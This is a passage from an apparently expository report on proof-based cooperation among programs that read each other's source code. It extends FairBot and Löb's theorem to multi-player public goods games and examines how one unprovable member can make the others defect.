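# Proof-based cooperation among three or more agents: Löb's theorem and group versions of FairBot

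## The game, the programs and Löb's theorem

Research on proof-based cooperation combines game theory and mathematical logic. It studies computer programs that play a game on their owners' behalf, read one another's source code before acting, and decide what to do by searching for proofs about one another's behaviour. These programs can represent software agents or human institutions with published rules, and *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) covers both. Most of the literature treats two programs at a time. In a group of three or more, each program must prove something about several others at once, and one unusual member can affect all the others. The main tool in both cases is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result about what a mathematical theory can prove about its own proofs.

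### A dilemma for four players

In a social dilemma, each participant does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but everyone is worse off if nobody cooperates than if everybody does. The best-known example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, has two players. The usual model for groups is the public goods game.

Four players each have 10 units of money. Each player either puts all 10 into a common pool (cooperates) or keeps them (defects). An organiser doubles the pool and divides it equally among all four, including anyone who put in nothing. The game is one-shot and the players choose at the same time, so they cannot reward or punish each other in a later round.

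A contribution of 10 becomes 20 in the pool, which pays 5 to each of the four players. The contributor therefore loses 5 overall, and the other three gain 5 each. With k contributors, each contributor ends with 5k and each free-rider with 10 + 5k.

| Number of contributors | Each contributor ends with | Each free-rider ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 15 | 25 |
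| 4 | 20 | – |

Suppose that m of the other three players contribute. A player who also contributes ends with 5(m + 1), and a player who keeps the money ends with 10 + 5m, which is 5 more for every value of m. So four players who each care only about their own payoff all keep their money and end with 10 each, when they could have had 20 each by all contributing. Game theorists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own choice, and it is the only one in this game. In the row with three contributors, each contributor gets 15, which is less than 20 but more than the 10 they would get if nobody contributed.

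### Programs in place of players

Now suppose that each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the source code of the other three as input and returns either "contribute" or "keep". This is an open-source game. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) defined a program equilibrium as a choice of programs, one per player, from which no single player gains by submitting a different program. It is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs. Tennenholtz stated the definition for any number of players, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) does the same. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, consider only two players for simplicity.

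The new game lets one player's program react to another's. Tennenholtz's example program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they cooperate. If one submits anything else, the other's copy defects, and the player who deviated gets at most the payoff of mutual defection. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot and trace the idea back to Howard and McAfee in the 1980s.

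The four-player version contributes if all four texts are identical and keeps the money otherwise. If all four players submit it, each gets 20. A player who submits a different program faces three programs that keep their money, and can get at most 10. Tennenholtz used the same method to prove more generally that an outcome is the result of some program equilibrium if it gives every player at least the lowest payoff the others can force on that player. When the programs detect that one player has deviated, they switch to actions that hold that player to this payoff. In the public goods game, they keep their money, and the payoff is 10.

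The theorem covers many outcomes, perhaps too many. In the table above, it also covers the outcome in which three players contribute and the fourth free-rides, since the payoffs of 15, 15, 15 and 25 are all above 10. Universal defection is still an equilibrium too, because no program can earn more than 10 against three programs that keep their money whatever source code they read. Reading source code therefore makes cooperation possible in equilibrium, but other equilibria remain.

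The more practical problem with CliqueBot is that its test for equal programs is what Critch (2016) calls "a fragile condition". If one copy has a different comment, the texts no longer match and both programs defect, even though comments have no effect on what a program does. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that this kind of cooperation needs prior coordination beyond the exchange of source code, since the owners must have agreed on the same text in advance. Howard wrote his version in the programming language BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory, so the two programs would have defected against each other.

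This problem is worse in a group. In the four-player game, changing one comment in one member's code means that every program finds at least one text that differs from its own. All four members then keep their money, and each gets 10 instead of 20, even though three of the texts are still identical and the change to the fourth doesn't affect behaviour. As an illustration, suppose that each member's text has an independent 5 per cent chance of containing a stray difference like this. Two texts are then both free of differences about 90 per cent of the time, four texts 81 per cent of the time, and twenty texts only 36 per cent of the time.

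One could give each program a list of acceptable texts. Barasz and colleagues considered this but found it only a partial fix, because someone must still choose the cooperators in advance. Or a program could run the others and see what they do, but if every program starts by running the others, none ever finishes. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, who call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle", look for ways to make simulation work anyway. The alternative is for the programs to reason about one another, which requires a language of proof.

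### Proof, provability and Löb's theorem

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. It has axioms about zero, counting, addition and multiplication, along with rules of inference. A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules, and the last line is the statement proved. A computer can check a proof line by line, but finding one may take a great deal of insight or time. The programs that Critch and colleagues describe go through all strings of text in alphabetical order and check whether each one is a proof of the given statement.

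PA is about numbers, but source code and proofs are text, and one can encode any text as a number. PA can therefore express "this program contributes when it receives those three programs as input" and "there is a proof of X in PA", which logicians write as □X. "PA proves X" is a statement about PA made from outside it, while □X is a sentence inside PA that expresses the same fact and can be used in PA's proofs like any other sentence.

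A theory is sound if everything it proves is true, and consistent if it never proves a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Soundness is the stronger property, since a theory that proves a contradiction proves something false. Mathematicians generally take PA to be sound.

Löb isolated three rules that □ obeys, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives them in this form ("→" means "if … then"):

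1. If PA proves X, then PA proves □X. Logicians call this rule necessitation. A proof of X is a finite text, checking it is a finite calculation, and PA can carry out any such calculation.
2. PA proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y). This is distributivity. Given a proof of "if X then Y" and a proof of X, write one after the other, add a final line, and the result is a proof of Y.
3. PA proves □X → □□X: if X is provable, then it is provable that X is provable. Necessitation starts from a proof that somebody actually has. Here PA reasons about a proof that may or may not exist, and concludes that if it did exist, PA could verify it.

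A fourth candidate is □X → X, "if X is provable, then X". Anyone who believes that PA is sound believes every instance of it. But by Löb's theorem, if PA proves □X → X, then PA proves X. PA can therefore prove that its proofs of X are reliable only when it can already prove X.

The Riemann Hypothesis is a famous unproved conjecture with consequences for the distribution of the prime numbers. By Löb's theorem, anyone who proved in PA that "if PA proves the Riemann Hypothesis, then the Riemann Hypothesis is true" would thereby have shown that PA proves the Riemann Hypothesis, even though the quoted statement sounds harmless.

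Replacing the Riemann Hypothesis with 0 = 1 gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Since 0 = 1 is false, "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to saying that PA does not prove 0 = 1, which means that PA is consistent. If PA could prove this, then by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1. So PA, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency.

Löb's theorem answered a question that the logician Leon Henkin had posed in 1952. Gödel had studied a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability and shown that PA does not prove it. Henkin asked whether PA proves a sentence B that is equivalent to its own provability, meaning that PA proves B ↔ □B. Löb showed that it does. Half of the equivalence is □B → B, and by Löb's theorem, if PA proves □B → B, then PA proves B. This is not obvious from the equivalence alone, which seems to allow B to be either provable and true or unprovable and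 false.

### FairBot and its group version

FairBot is the two-player program that cooperates exactly when it finds a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates with it. Its code has to refer to itself, and there are standard techniques for writing a program that contains a description of its own text. Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot checks how the other program behaves rather than how its code is written, so it doesn't defect merely because a comment differs.

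Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates while its opponent defects. FairBot is unexploitable as long as PA is sound, because it cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent cooperates, and a sound theory proves only true statements.

For a group, the natural extension is a program that cooperates exactly when it finds a proof that all other members cooperate. Call it group FairBot. Write A₁ for "member 1 cooperates", and likewise A₂, A₃ and A₄. Member 1's rule in the public goods game is then

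A₁ ↔ □(A₂ ∧ A₃ ∧ A₄),

where "↔" means "exactly when" and "∧" means "and". The other three members have the same rule with the indices exchanged. The letter E stands for A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ A₃ ∧ A₄, "every member of the group cooperates".

The argument for unexploitability carries over. If a group FairBot contributes, it has found a proof that the other three contribute. By soundness they do, so all four contribute and the group FairBot gets 20. Otherwise it keeps its money and gets at least 10. A group FairBot therefore never contributes in a partly cooperating group, where the table gives contributors 5, 10 or 15.

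Both definitions are idealised, because PA has infinitely many proofs and a program that never found the one it was looking for would search forever. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore let their programs consult an oracle, an imaginary device that reports at once whether a proof exists. They also describe a version of FairBot that searches only proofs up to a fixed length. Some later papers call such a program DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation".

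### The regress

When all four players submit group FairBot, each member contributes only if there is a proof that the other three contribute. Member 1 therefore needs a proof that member 2 contributes, but finding one seems to require first proving that there is a proof that member 1 contributes. With two programs this gives a single chain, in which A proves that B proves that A proves, and so on. With four, the chain branches because each member's action depends on the actions of three others, and after three steps there are 27 claims to settle. Proofs are finite, so none can contain an endless chain, and it seems that no program can find the proof it needs in order to contribute.

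Given soundness, if even one of the four programs contributes, then by the argument above all of them do. This eliminates 14 of the 16 possible combinations of actions, leaving only the two in which everyone contributes or everyone keeps their money. Both fit the rule. If the proofs exist, the programs find them and contribute, as proved. If there are no proofs, all four keep their money, and their searches have missed nothing. Barasz and colleagues note that for two FairBots, too, either outcome seems philosophically consistent. But the programs are fixed texts, so only one of the two outcomes actually occurs. Since a program keeps its money whenever its search fails, for whatever reason, it would seem that all four end with 10 each if no proof can settle the question.

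Most people who meet the puzzle reason this way. At several talks, Critch and colleagues put the two-player question, with programs that search only proofs up to a fixed length, to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. These listeners were well used to reasoning about programs that refer to themselves. After around five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95 per cent guessed that the search would find no proof and the program would defect, most often because of the endless chain. The count is informal, and the answers were not independent because people had just discussed the question with each other.

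## From two FairBots to a whole group, 2013–2014

Two FairBots do cooperate with each other, and the proof takes five lines given Löb's theorem. Vladimir Slepnev found the proof and wrote it up in an unpublished draft, which LaVictoire and colleagues date to 2012. Barasz and colleagues reproduced it with his permission in their 2014 paper, which grew out of a workshop the Machine Intelligence Research Institute held in Berkeley in April 2013.

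Slepnev had started from a puzzle about a single program, which he had described by October 2010 in *AI cooperation in practice*, writing as Cousin it. The program has access to its own source code and searches all proofs up to some length for one showing that it returns 1. If it finds one, it returns 1. Otherwise it does the same for 2, then for 3, and if all three searches fail it returns 0. Slepnev argued that the program returns 1, though he warned that his proof was probably wrong or incomplete. He also asked about two programs that try to prove things about each other and might be very different, such as "a human-created AI versus an extraterrestrial crystalloid AI".

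### The five-line proof

Take two FairBots with different source code. Let A stand for "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B for "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". PA proves each of the following:

1. (□A → B) ∧ (□B → A). These are the two programs' rules, which PA can establish by going through their code. FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot 1 does, and vice versa.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). This follows from line 1 by ordinary logic.
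3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). A proof of "A and B" becomes a proof of A with one more step, and likewise for B.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This combines lines 3 and 2.
5. A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

So PA proves that both programs cooperate. Each program searches PA's proofs, finds the one it needs and cooperates.

The argument is even shorter if the two programs are identical. A and B are then the same statement, the program's rule gives □A → A, and A follows by Löb's theorem. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* points out that "FairBot cooperates with its copy" is equivalent to its own provability, which makes it the kind of sentence Henkin asked about. Barasz and colleagues call it "a tidy logical accident" that the two agents are the same, and they give the longer proof to show that cooperation doesn't depend on it.

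### What happened to the regress

The five lines may feel like a trick because the last one just applies Löb's theorem. The regress seemed to rule out a finite proof, so readers may still wonder where the proof is.

It is inside the proof of Löb's theorem, which Critch and colleagues outline in words for this case. Let E say that every member of the group cooperates (for two programs, E is A ∧ B). The techniques that let a program contain a description of its own text also give a sentence Ψ for which PA proves

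Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → E).

In words, Ψ says "if PA proves this sentence, then everyone cooperates". PA then proves each of these lines:

1. Ψ → (□Ψ → E), which is half of the equivalence.
2. □Ψ → □(□Ψ → E), by necessitation and distributivity.
3. □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □E), by distributivity again.
4. □Ψ → □□Ψ, because whatever is provable is provably provable.
5. □Ψ → □E, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □E → E, from the programs' rules.
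7. □Ψ → E, from lines 5 and 6.
8. Ψ, because line 7 is what Ψ says.
9. □Ψ, by necessitation from line 8.
10. E, from lines 7 and 9.

The loop is in the definition of Ψ, which is a finite piece of text, and none of these lines has the form "A proves that B proves that A proves". The regress argument relied on the assumption that a proof would have to settle one program's action, then the other's, then the first one's again, without end.

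Critch and colleagues concede that this may leave the reader unsatisfied, since Ψ is hard to relate to anything the agents do. Payor's lemma, which came later, needs no such sentence. In the list, the programs' rules appear only in line 6, so any set of programs for which PA proves □E → E will cooperate, however many programs there are.

### An open problem about groups

Barasz and colleagues proved their theorem for two programs, and among their closing open problems they ask what changes in games with more than two players. Their example is about dividing a fixed prize, not contributing to a public good. Three agents, each with the others' source code, lose the prize unless a majority agrees on how to split it. Barasz and colleagues write that such an agreement is harder to imagine than two agents cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

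It is harder, as an example shows. Suppose the prize is 30 and someone proposes 10 each. Members 1 and 2 would both rather take 15 and leave member 3 with nothing, and they are a majority. Member 3 can then offer 20 to member 1 and keep 10, which both prefer. Member 2 can reply by offering member 3 half of the prize. This never settles, because in any split somebody gets something, and the other two could take it and share it.

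A FairBot-like rule doesn't help here. Suppose that, for every split, each program agrees to it exactly when it finds a proof that the other two agree to it. By the argument from Löb's theorem, PA would prove that all three agree to 10 each, and also that all three agree to 15, 15 and 0. No program can agree to both, so no program can follow the rule for every split. The programs would have to consider the splits in some order, and their owners want different orders.

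Even two players can face this problem. Barasz and colleagues note that in other games the natural analogues of FairBot leave their owners with a coordination or bargaining problem and give no insight into how to solve it. The situation is worse in matching pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, a later paper, proves that the game has no Nash equilibrium when programs of this proof-searching kind play it, because for any finite set of programs on one side, the other side has a program that beats them all.

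Unanimous contribution to a common pool avoids these problems because it leaves the four owners nothing to bargain over. There is only one way for everybody to contribute, all four owners prefer it to nobody contributing, and every group FairBot's code already specifies it.

### Three members, then any number

The 2014 paper doesn't give a proof for groups of FairBots, but its two-player proof needs little change. The derivation here begins with three members. PA proves each line:

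1. A₁ ↔ □(A₂ ∧ A₃), A₂ ↔ □(A₁ ∧ A₃) and A₃ ↔ □(A₁ ∧ A₂). These are the three programs' rules.
2. E → (A₂ ∧ A₃). If everyone contributes, then members 2 and 3 do.
3. □E → □(A₂ ∧ A₃), by necessitation and distributivity from line 2.
4. □E → A₁, from line 3 and member 1's rule.
5. □E → A₂, by the same steps with A₁ ∧ A₃ in place of A₂ ∧ A₃.
6. □E → A₃, by the same steps with A₁ ∧ A₂.
7. □E → E, since lines 4, 5 and 6 together say that if E is provable, all three contribute.
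8. E, by Löb's theorem.

PA therefore proves that all three contribute. Since it proves A₂ ∧ A₃, member 1's search succeeds and member 1 contributes. The other two contribute for the same reason.

For n members, the rule of member i is

A_i ↔ □(all members other than i contribute).

Let A_i be the statement that member i contributes, and E the statement that every member contributes. E implies that all members other than i contribute, so □E implies that this is provable. By the rule, □E therefore implies A_i. This holds for every i, so PA proves □E → E, and Löb's theorem gives E. The argument uses Löb's theorem once and needs one short implication per member, which makes four for the four-player public goods game.

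The argument applies Löb's theorem to E because a proof of E gives every member what it needs at the same time. Applying the theorem to each member separately, by showing □A₁ → A₁, might work with two programs, because a proof that FairBot 1 cooperates is enough to make FairBot 2 cooperate. With three, that proof isn't enough, because member 2 also needs a proof that member 3 cooperates.

Differences in comments and coding style don't prevent cooperation, since they don't affect the rule that PA derives from the code. Twenty group FairBots all contribute, even if twenty people wrote them in twenty programming languages.

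The derivation also uses only half of each rule, the half that says a member contributes if the proof exists. So a program can join the group without being a FairBot, as long as PA proves □E → A_i for it. Three examples, again derived here:

- A program that contributes whatever the others do. PA proves A_i outright.
- A group version of the program in *Loebian cooperation version 2*, a post with sections of Slepnev's draft. His two-player program cooperates if it finds a proof that both programs choose the same action. In a group it would look for a proof that all members choose the same action. E implies this, so a proof of E gives it the proof it wants.
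- A group version of CIMCIC, a two-player program from Critch and colleagues that cooperates if it finds a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. They proved that CIMCIC cooperates with its copy and with a FairBot if both may search long enough proofs. In a group it would look for a proof of "if I contribute, so does everyone else", which also follows from E.

### Why universal defection is not a solution

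Two outcomes seemed to fit the programs' rules, one in which everyone contributes and one in which everyone keeps their money. The Löb proof shows that everyone contributes, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with the other outcome.

Without □, the rules become A₁ ↔ (A₂ ∧ A₃ ∧ A₄) and so on, so each player contributes if and only if the other three do. These rules have exactly two solutions: either all four players contribute or all four keep their money. No mixed outcome is possible, because if even one player keeps the money, the other three must do the same. Nothing in the rules favours either solution.

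Now put the □ back. To test whether "nobody contributes" is still a solution, replace every A_i with a plain falsehood, 0 = 1. Each rule becomes

0 = 1 ↔ □(0 = 1).

If nobody contributes, replacing every A_i with a falsehood such as 0 = 1 gives 0 = 1 ↔ □(0 = 1). This is true because both sides are false, the right side because PA is consistent. But PA also proves the rules of the actual programs, since they follow from the source code. For "nobody contributes" to be a solution in that stronger sense, PA would have to prove 0 = 1 ↔ □(0 = 1), which amounts to proving that PA does not prove 0 = 1. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it can't. Replacing every A_i with a truth such as 0 = 0 gives 0 = 0 ↔ □(0 = 0), which PA proves easily.

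Universal defection looked acceptable because both it and universal cooperation appear consistent to someone who reasons about the programs from outside and assumes that PA is consistent. Only universal cooperation is consistent with what PA can prove.

The general result behind this is a theorem about fixed points, that is, assignments of actions that satisfy all the rules at once. If every unknown statement in a rule stands inside a □, the rule has a solution, and any two solutions are provably equivalent. Barasz and colleagues state uniqueness as Theorem 4.3 and then carry it over from provability logic to PA. If PA proves X ↔ φ(X) and Y ↔ φ(Y), where φ is such a rule, it also proves X ↔ Y. Alberucci and Facchini's *On Modal µ-Calculus and Gödel-Löb Logic* credits the existence of solutions to de Jongh and Sambin, and uniqueness to Bernardi, de Jongh and Sambin, all working independently.

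A group of n members has n rules in n unknowns, so it needs a version of the theorem that covers several rules at once. *A primer on provability logic* states that version. A commenter there proves that a solution exists by solving one rule for its own unknown, substituting the answer into the remaining rules, and repeating, much as one solves simultaneous equations.

### Computing the outcome on a chain of worlds

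One can work out the unique solution by hand using provability logic. The formulas of this logic (GL, after Gödel and Löb) contain only letters for statements, the usual connectives and □. GL adds distributivity, necessitation and the axiom □(□X → X) → □X, a version of Löb's theorem, to ordinary logic. If GL proves a formula, PA proves it for any arithmetical statements put in place of the letters.

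Logicians check formulas of GL using "worlds". Each world makes every letter true or false, and some worlds are visible from others. □X is true at a world if X is true at every world visible from it. If world 1 is visible from world 2, and world 0 from world 1, then world 0 must be visible from world 2. There must also be no infinite path from world to world. Alberucci and Facchini give the theorem that GL proves exactly those formulas that hold at every world of every such arrangement. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* describes the worlds, for games, as levels of imagination: the real situation, then one player imagining the other, then the imagined player imagining the first one, and so on.

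For programs like FairBot, the simplest arrangement of worlds is enough. The worlds form a chain numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each has access to all lower-numbered worlds and no others. Here is the calculation for four group FairBots.

No world is visible from world 0, so □X is true there for every X, just as "all my sisters are doctors" is true of someone with no sisters. Each program's condition therefore holds, and all four contribute at world 0. Only world 0 is visible from world 1, and all four contribute there, so "PA proves that the other three contribute" is true at world 1 and all four contribute at world 1 too. In general, if all four contribute at every world below n, they also contribute at world n. By induction, they contribute at every world.

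The solution is also unique, because the actions at each world depend only on what happens at lower worlds. If one starts by assuming that nobody contributes at any world and applies the rules repeatedly, everyone contributes at world 0 after one round, at worlds 0 and 1 after two rounds, and at the lowest n worlds after n rounds, so every world is eventually reached. Starting from the assumption that everyone contributes at every world gives the same answer immediately. This is a case of a lemma of Alberucci and Facchini, which states that when there are no infinite paths, the solution that makes as little as possible true is the same as the one that makes as much as possible true.

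World 0 on its own is a poor guide to what the programs do. Compare the four group FairBots with a single FairBot whose opponent is DefectBot, the program that always defects:

| World | Visible worlds | Four group FairBots | FairBot against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | all contribute | cooperates |
| 1 | 0 | all contribute | defects |
| 2 | 0, 1 | all contribute | defects |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2 | all contribute | defects |

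Every □ statement is true at world 0, including "PA proves that DefectBot cooperates." That statement is false at world 1 and all higher worlds, because each has a lower world where DefectBot defects. PA does not actually prove that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot defects against it.

The high worlds give the right answer because only deeply nested statements have the wrong truth value there. "PA proves 0 = 1" is true only at world 0. "PA proves that PA proves 0 = 1" is true only at worlds 0 and 1, and each further nesting adds one more world. All of these statements are actually false, so every world has the wrong truth value for some of them. But the formula that solves the programs' rules nests boxes only to a fixed depth. At worlds above that depth, everything in the formula has its real truth value, so the action is the same at all of them and is the one the program actually takes.

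The exceptions at low worlds show which assumptions a proof needs. Four group FairBots contribute at every world, so GL proves that they do, and therefore PA does too. FairBot defects against DefectBot at every world except world 0, where PA is inconsistent. PA can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because an inconsistent PA would prove anything, including that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot would then cooperate. PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent, can prove it.

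Two of the people who wrote the 2014 paper also wrote a program that calculates what two such agents do against each other, and they used it to check the paper's results. The general problem of deciding what GL proves is PSPACE-complete, which means that no efficient method is known for the hardest cases, but according to *A primer on provability logic* the program was fast enough for all the examples in the paper.

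### The mirror rule

At world 0 every search for a proof succeeds, so each program takes the action it takes when it finds a proof. The induction then shows that the programs take the same action at every later world in the chain. FairBot contributes when it finds a proof, so a group of FairBots all contribute. Barasz and colleagues make this point in a footnote, saying that the "positive criterion for action" breaks the symmetry between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

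If this is right, swapping the two actions should swap the outcome, and it does. Critch and colleagues study a two-player program called CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection"), which defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects and otherwise cooperates. When two copies play each other and both can search long enough proofs, they both defect.

In a group, the rule has two versions. A member keeps its money if it finds a proof that all the others keep theirs, or, more cautiously, if it finds a proof that at least one of them does. Under both versions everyone defects, and the derivation matches the one for group FairBots. Let N be the statement that nobody contributes. N implies that all the others keep their money, and hence that at least one of them does. So under either version, if N is provable, each member finds the proof it needs and keeps its money. PA therefore proves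 □N → N, and by Löb's theorem it proves N.

Critch and colleagues report that many readers expect the opposite. CUPOD seems nicer because it cooperates by default and, if its theory is sound, never defects against an opponent who cooperates. FairBot defects by default. But programs that can read one another's code will find the self-fulfilling proof, which for CUPOD is a proof of defection. Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first consider moving from policies like CUPOD's to policies like FairBot's. This is only an analogy, since no institution has a rule book precise enough for the theorem to apply.

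### Members with different proof systems

So far every member has searched for proofs in PA. Owners who never spoke to each other might well choose different theories. Barasz and colleagues remark that two FairBots with different theories still cooperate if the theories have a suitable common core. For n members, write Prov_i(X) for "member i's theory proves X", and Prov_S(X) for "the core theory S proves X". The restated condition is that there is a theory S such that

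- Löb's theorem holds for S,
- every member's theory proves everything that S proves, and S proves that this is so, and
- S proves every member's rule from its source code.

Reasoning inside S, suppose Prov_S(E). Then S also proves that all members other than i contribute, and so does member i's theory, since it proves whatever S proves. By member i's rule, A_i follows. This holds for every i, so E follows. S therefore proves Prov_S(E) → E, and by Löb's theorem S proves E. Every member's own theory then proves E as well, so every member finds a proof that the others contribute.

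The members' theories may even contradict one another. Barasz and colleagues give the example of one FairBot that uses PA+1 and another that uses PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. These theories contradict each other on whether PA is consistent, but both contain PA, which can serve as S, so the two FairBots cooperate. A group of four also cooperates if the other two members use plain PA.

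### How safe a group FairBot is

The Löb proof doesn't use the half of the rule that says a member contributes only if the proof exists. That half makes a group FairBot unexploitable, provided its theory is sound.

Here the member's own theory has to be sound, and a common core isn't enough. Take the member that uses PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. That axiom does no harm among group FairBots. Now suppose the other three members are instead programs that each contribute only if they find a PA proof of 0 = 1. No such proof exists, so the three keep their money. But the first member's theory proves that PA proves 0 = 1, and therefore that all three contribute. So that member alone contributes its 10 units and ends with 5, the worst payoff in the game.

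With sound theories, the protection extends to the whole group. The only payoff above 20 in the four-player game is the 25 that a player gets by keeping the money while the other three contribute. This can't happen if one of those three is a group FairBot, because a group FairBot contributes only when everyone does. So if all four owners submit group FairBots, each gets 20 and none can gain by switching to another program, which makes this a program equilibrium. Two or three owners who switch together can't gain either, since at least one group FairBot remains. If all four switch, one of them can get 25 only while the other three drop to 15. Game theorists call an equilibrium strong if no coalition can deviate to the benefit of all its members. By the argument above, which is this report's own, four group FairBots form a strong equilibrium.

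Barasz and colleagues criticize FairBot for cooperating with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, because in the two-player game FairBot could earn more by defecting. They therefore propose PrudentBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with a copy of itself, and it defects against CooperateBot.

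The complaint is much weaker in a group. Suppose that m of the other three players are CooperateBots and the rest are group FairBots. The fourth player gets 20 by contributing. If the fourth player keeps the money instead, the group FairBots keep theirs too and only the m CooperateBots contribute, so the fourth player gets 10 + 5m. With one CooperateBot that is 15, a loss of 5. With two it is 20, the same as contributing. The fourth player gains by keeping the money only if all three of the others are CooperateBots.

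## How one unprovable member makes the others defect

The Löb proof for a group needs PA to prove one implication about every member: if PA proves that everyone contributes, then that member contributes. If PA can't prove this for even one program, every group FairBot can end up defecting, because each needs a proof that all the others contribute. That program may be a defector, or it may contribute for a reason PA can't verify.

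The examples below have three members. Members 1 and 2 are group FairBots, with the rules A₁ ↔ □(A₂ ∧ A₃) and A₂ ↔ □(A₁ ∧ A₃), and member 3 is another program. No source works through these groups, so the derivations are new here. The derivations use the chain of worlds, where □X is true at a world if X holds at every lower one, and the high worlds show what the programs actually do. A third group FairBot would act as the first two do, so the payoffs are those of the four-player game with three group FairBots.

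### A member that always defects

If member 3 always keeps its money, PA can prove this by going through the code. "Members 2 and 3 both contribute" is then equivalent to a contradiction, and member 1's rule shrinks to

A₁ ↔ □(0 = 1).

Member 2's rule shrinks in the same way. PA is consistent, so neither search succeeds and both members keep their money.

| World | Members 1 and 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|
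| 0 | contribute | keeps |
| 1 | keep | keeps |
| 2 and above | keep | keeps |

In the four-player game everyone ends with 10.

PA can't prove this outcome, just as it can't prove that a single FairBot defects against DefectBot. "Member 1 keeps its money" is equivalent here to "PA does not prove 0 = 1", which PA can't prove by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

More generally, there is no statement X for which PA proves that a search for a proof of X will fail. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so if even one statement has no proof in PA, PA is consistent. A proof in PA that X is unprovable would therefore lead to a proof of PA's own consistency, which PA cannot provide if it is consistent. When a search does succeed, PA can prove that it does, because the proof it finds can be checked in PA.

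Critch and colleagues call cooperation legible if other programs can easily verify it. A FairBot's contribution is legible to PA because it follows from a successful search, but PA cannot verify a FairBot's defection or the contribution of any program that contributes because a search in PA has failed.

### A member that contributes by default

Let member 3 follow the more cautious group version of CUPOD's rule, keeping its money if it finds a proof that at least one other member does:

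A₃ ↔ ¬□(¬A₁ ∨ ¬A₂),

where "¬" means "not" and "∨" means "or".

Every search succeeds at world 0, so the two FairBots contribute there and member 3 keeps its money. At world 1, the FairBots look for a proof that member 3 contributes. Member 3 doesn't contribute at world 0, so the search fails and they keep their money. Member 3 looks for a proof that a FairBot keeps its money. Both FairBots contribute at world 0, so this search fails too and member 3 contributes. The same searches fail at every later world, because world 0 is visible from all of them.

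| World | Members 1 and 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | contribute | keeps |
| 1 | keep | contributes |
| 2 and above | keep | contributes |

Member 3 is the only contributor. In the four-player game it ends with 5, the worst possible payoff, and each FairBot ends with 15. Member 3 would have protected itself if it had found a proof that a FairBot defects, but such a proof would establish PA's consistency, which PA cannot prove. The FairBots would have contributed if they had found a proof that member 3 does, but its contribution depends on its search failing, and PA cannot prove that the search fails. Unexploitability protects a FairBot's owner but not the other members.

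With two CUPOD-like members and one FairBot, the outcome depends on whether the two need a proof about one other member or about all of them. Suppose each keeps its money if it finds a proof that at least one other member keeps its money. A proof that both keep their money would be enough to make both do so, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and nobody contributes. If each instead needs a proof that all the others keep their money, it has to prove that the FairBot keeps its money. PA can't prove this, so both contribute and the FairBot exploits them.

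Critch and colleagues asked the two-player version of this question for programs that search only proofs up to a fixed length. They conjectured that FairBot (their DUPOC) defects and CUPOD cooperates, and listed it as an open problem. Without a limit on length, the chain of worlds confirms the conjecture, because removing one FairBot from the table changes nothing. With a limit, Critch and colleagues saw a gap in the argument from symmetry. The argument is that the two programs look like mirror images, so they should take opposite actions, and FairBot must be the one that defects because it never cooperates with a defector. However, swapping the letters C and D in the programs doesn't swap them inside the proof checker, so mirrored searches aren't guaranteed to have the same result.

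Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap in 2026 for a proof system of their own. They add a symbol for each of the two actions to the language of PA, along with an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. A FairBot and a CUPOD with the same bound therefore either both find the proof they seek or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot would have proved that CUPOD cooperates while CUPOD defected, which soundness rules out. Both therefore fail, so FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever the bound.

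This argument doesn't settle the three-member game with bounded searches, because swapping cooperation and defection turns two FairBots and one CUPOD into a different group, two CUPODs and one FairBot.

### A member that contributes only if PA is consistent

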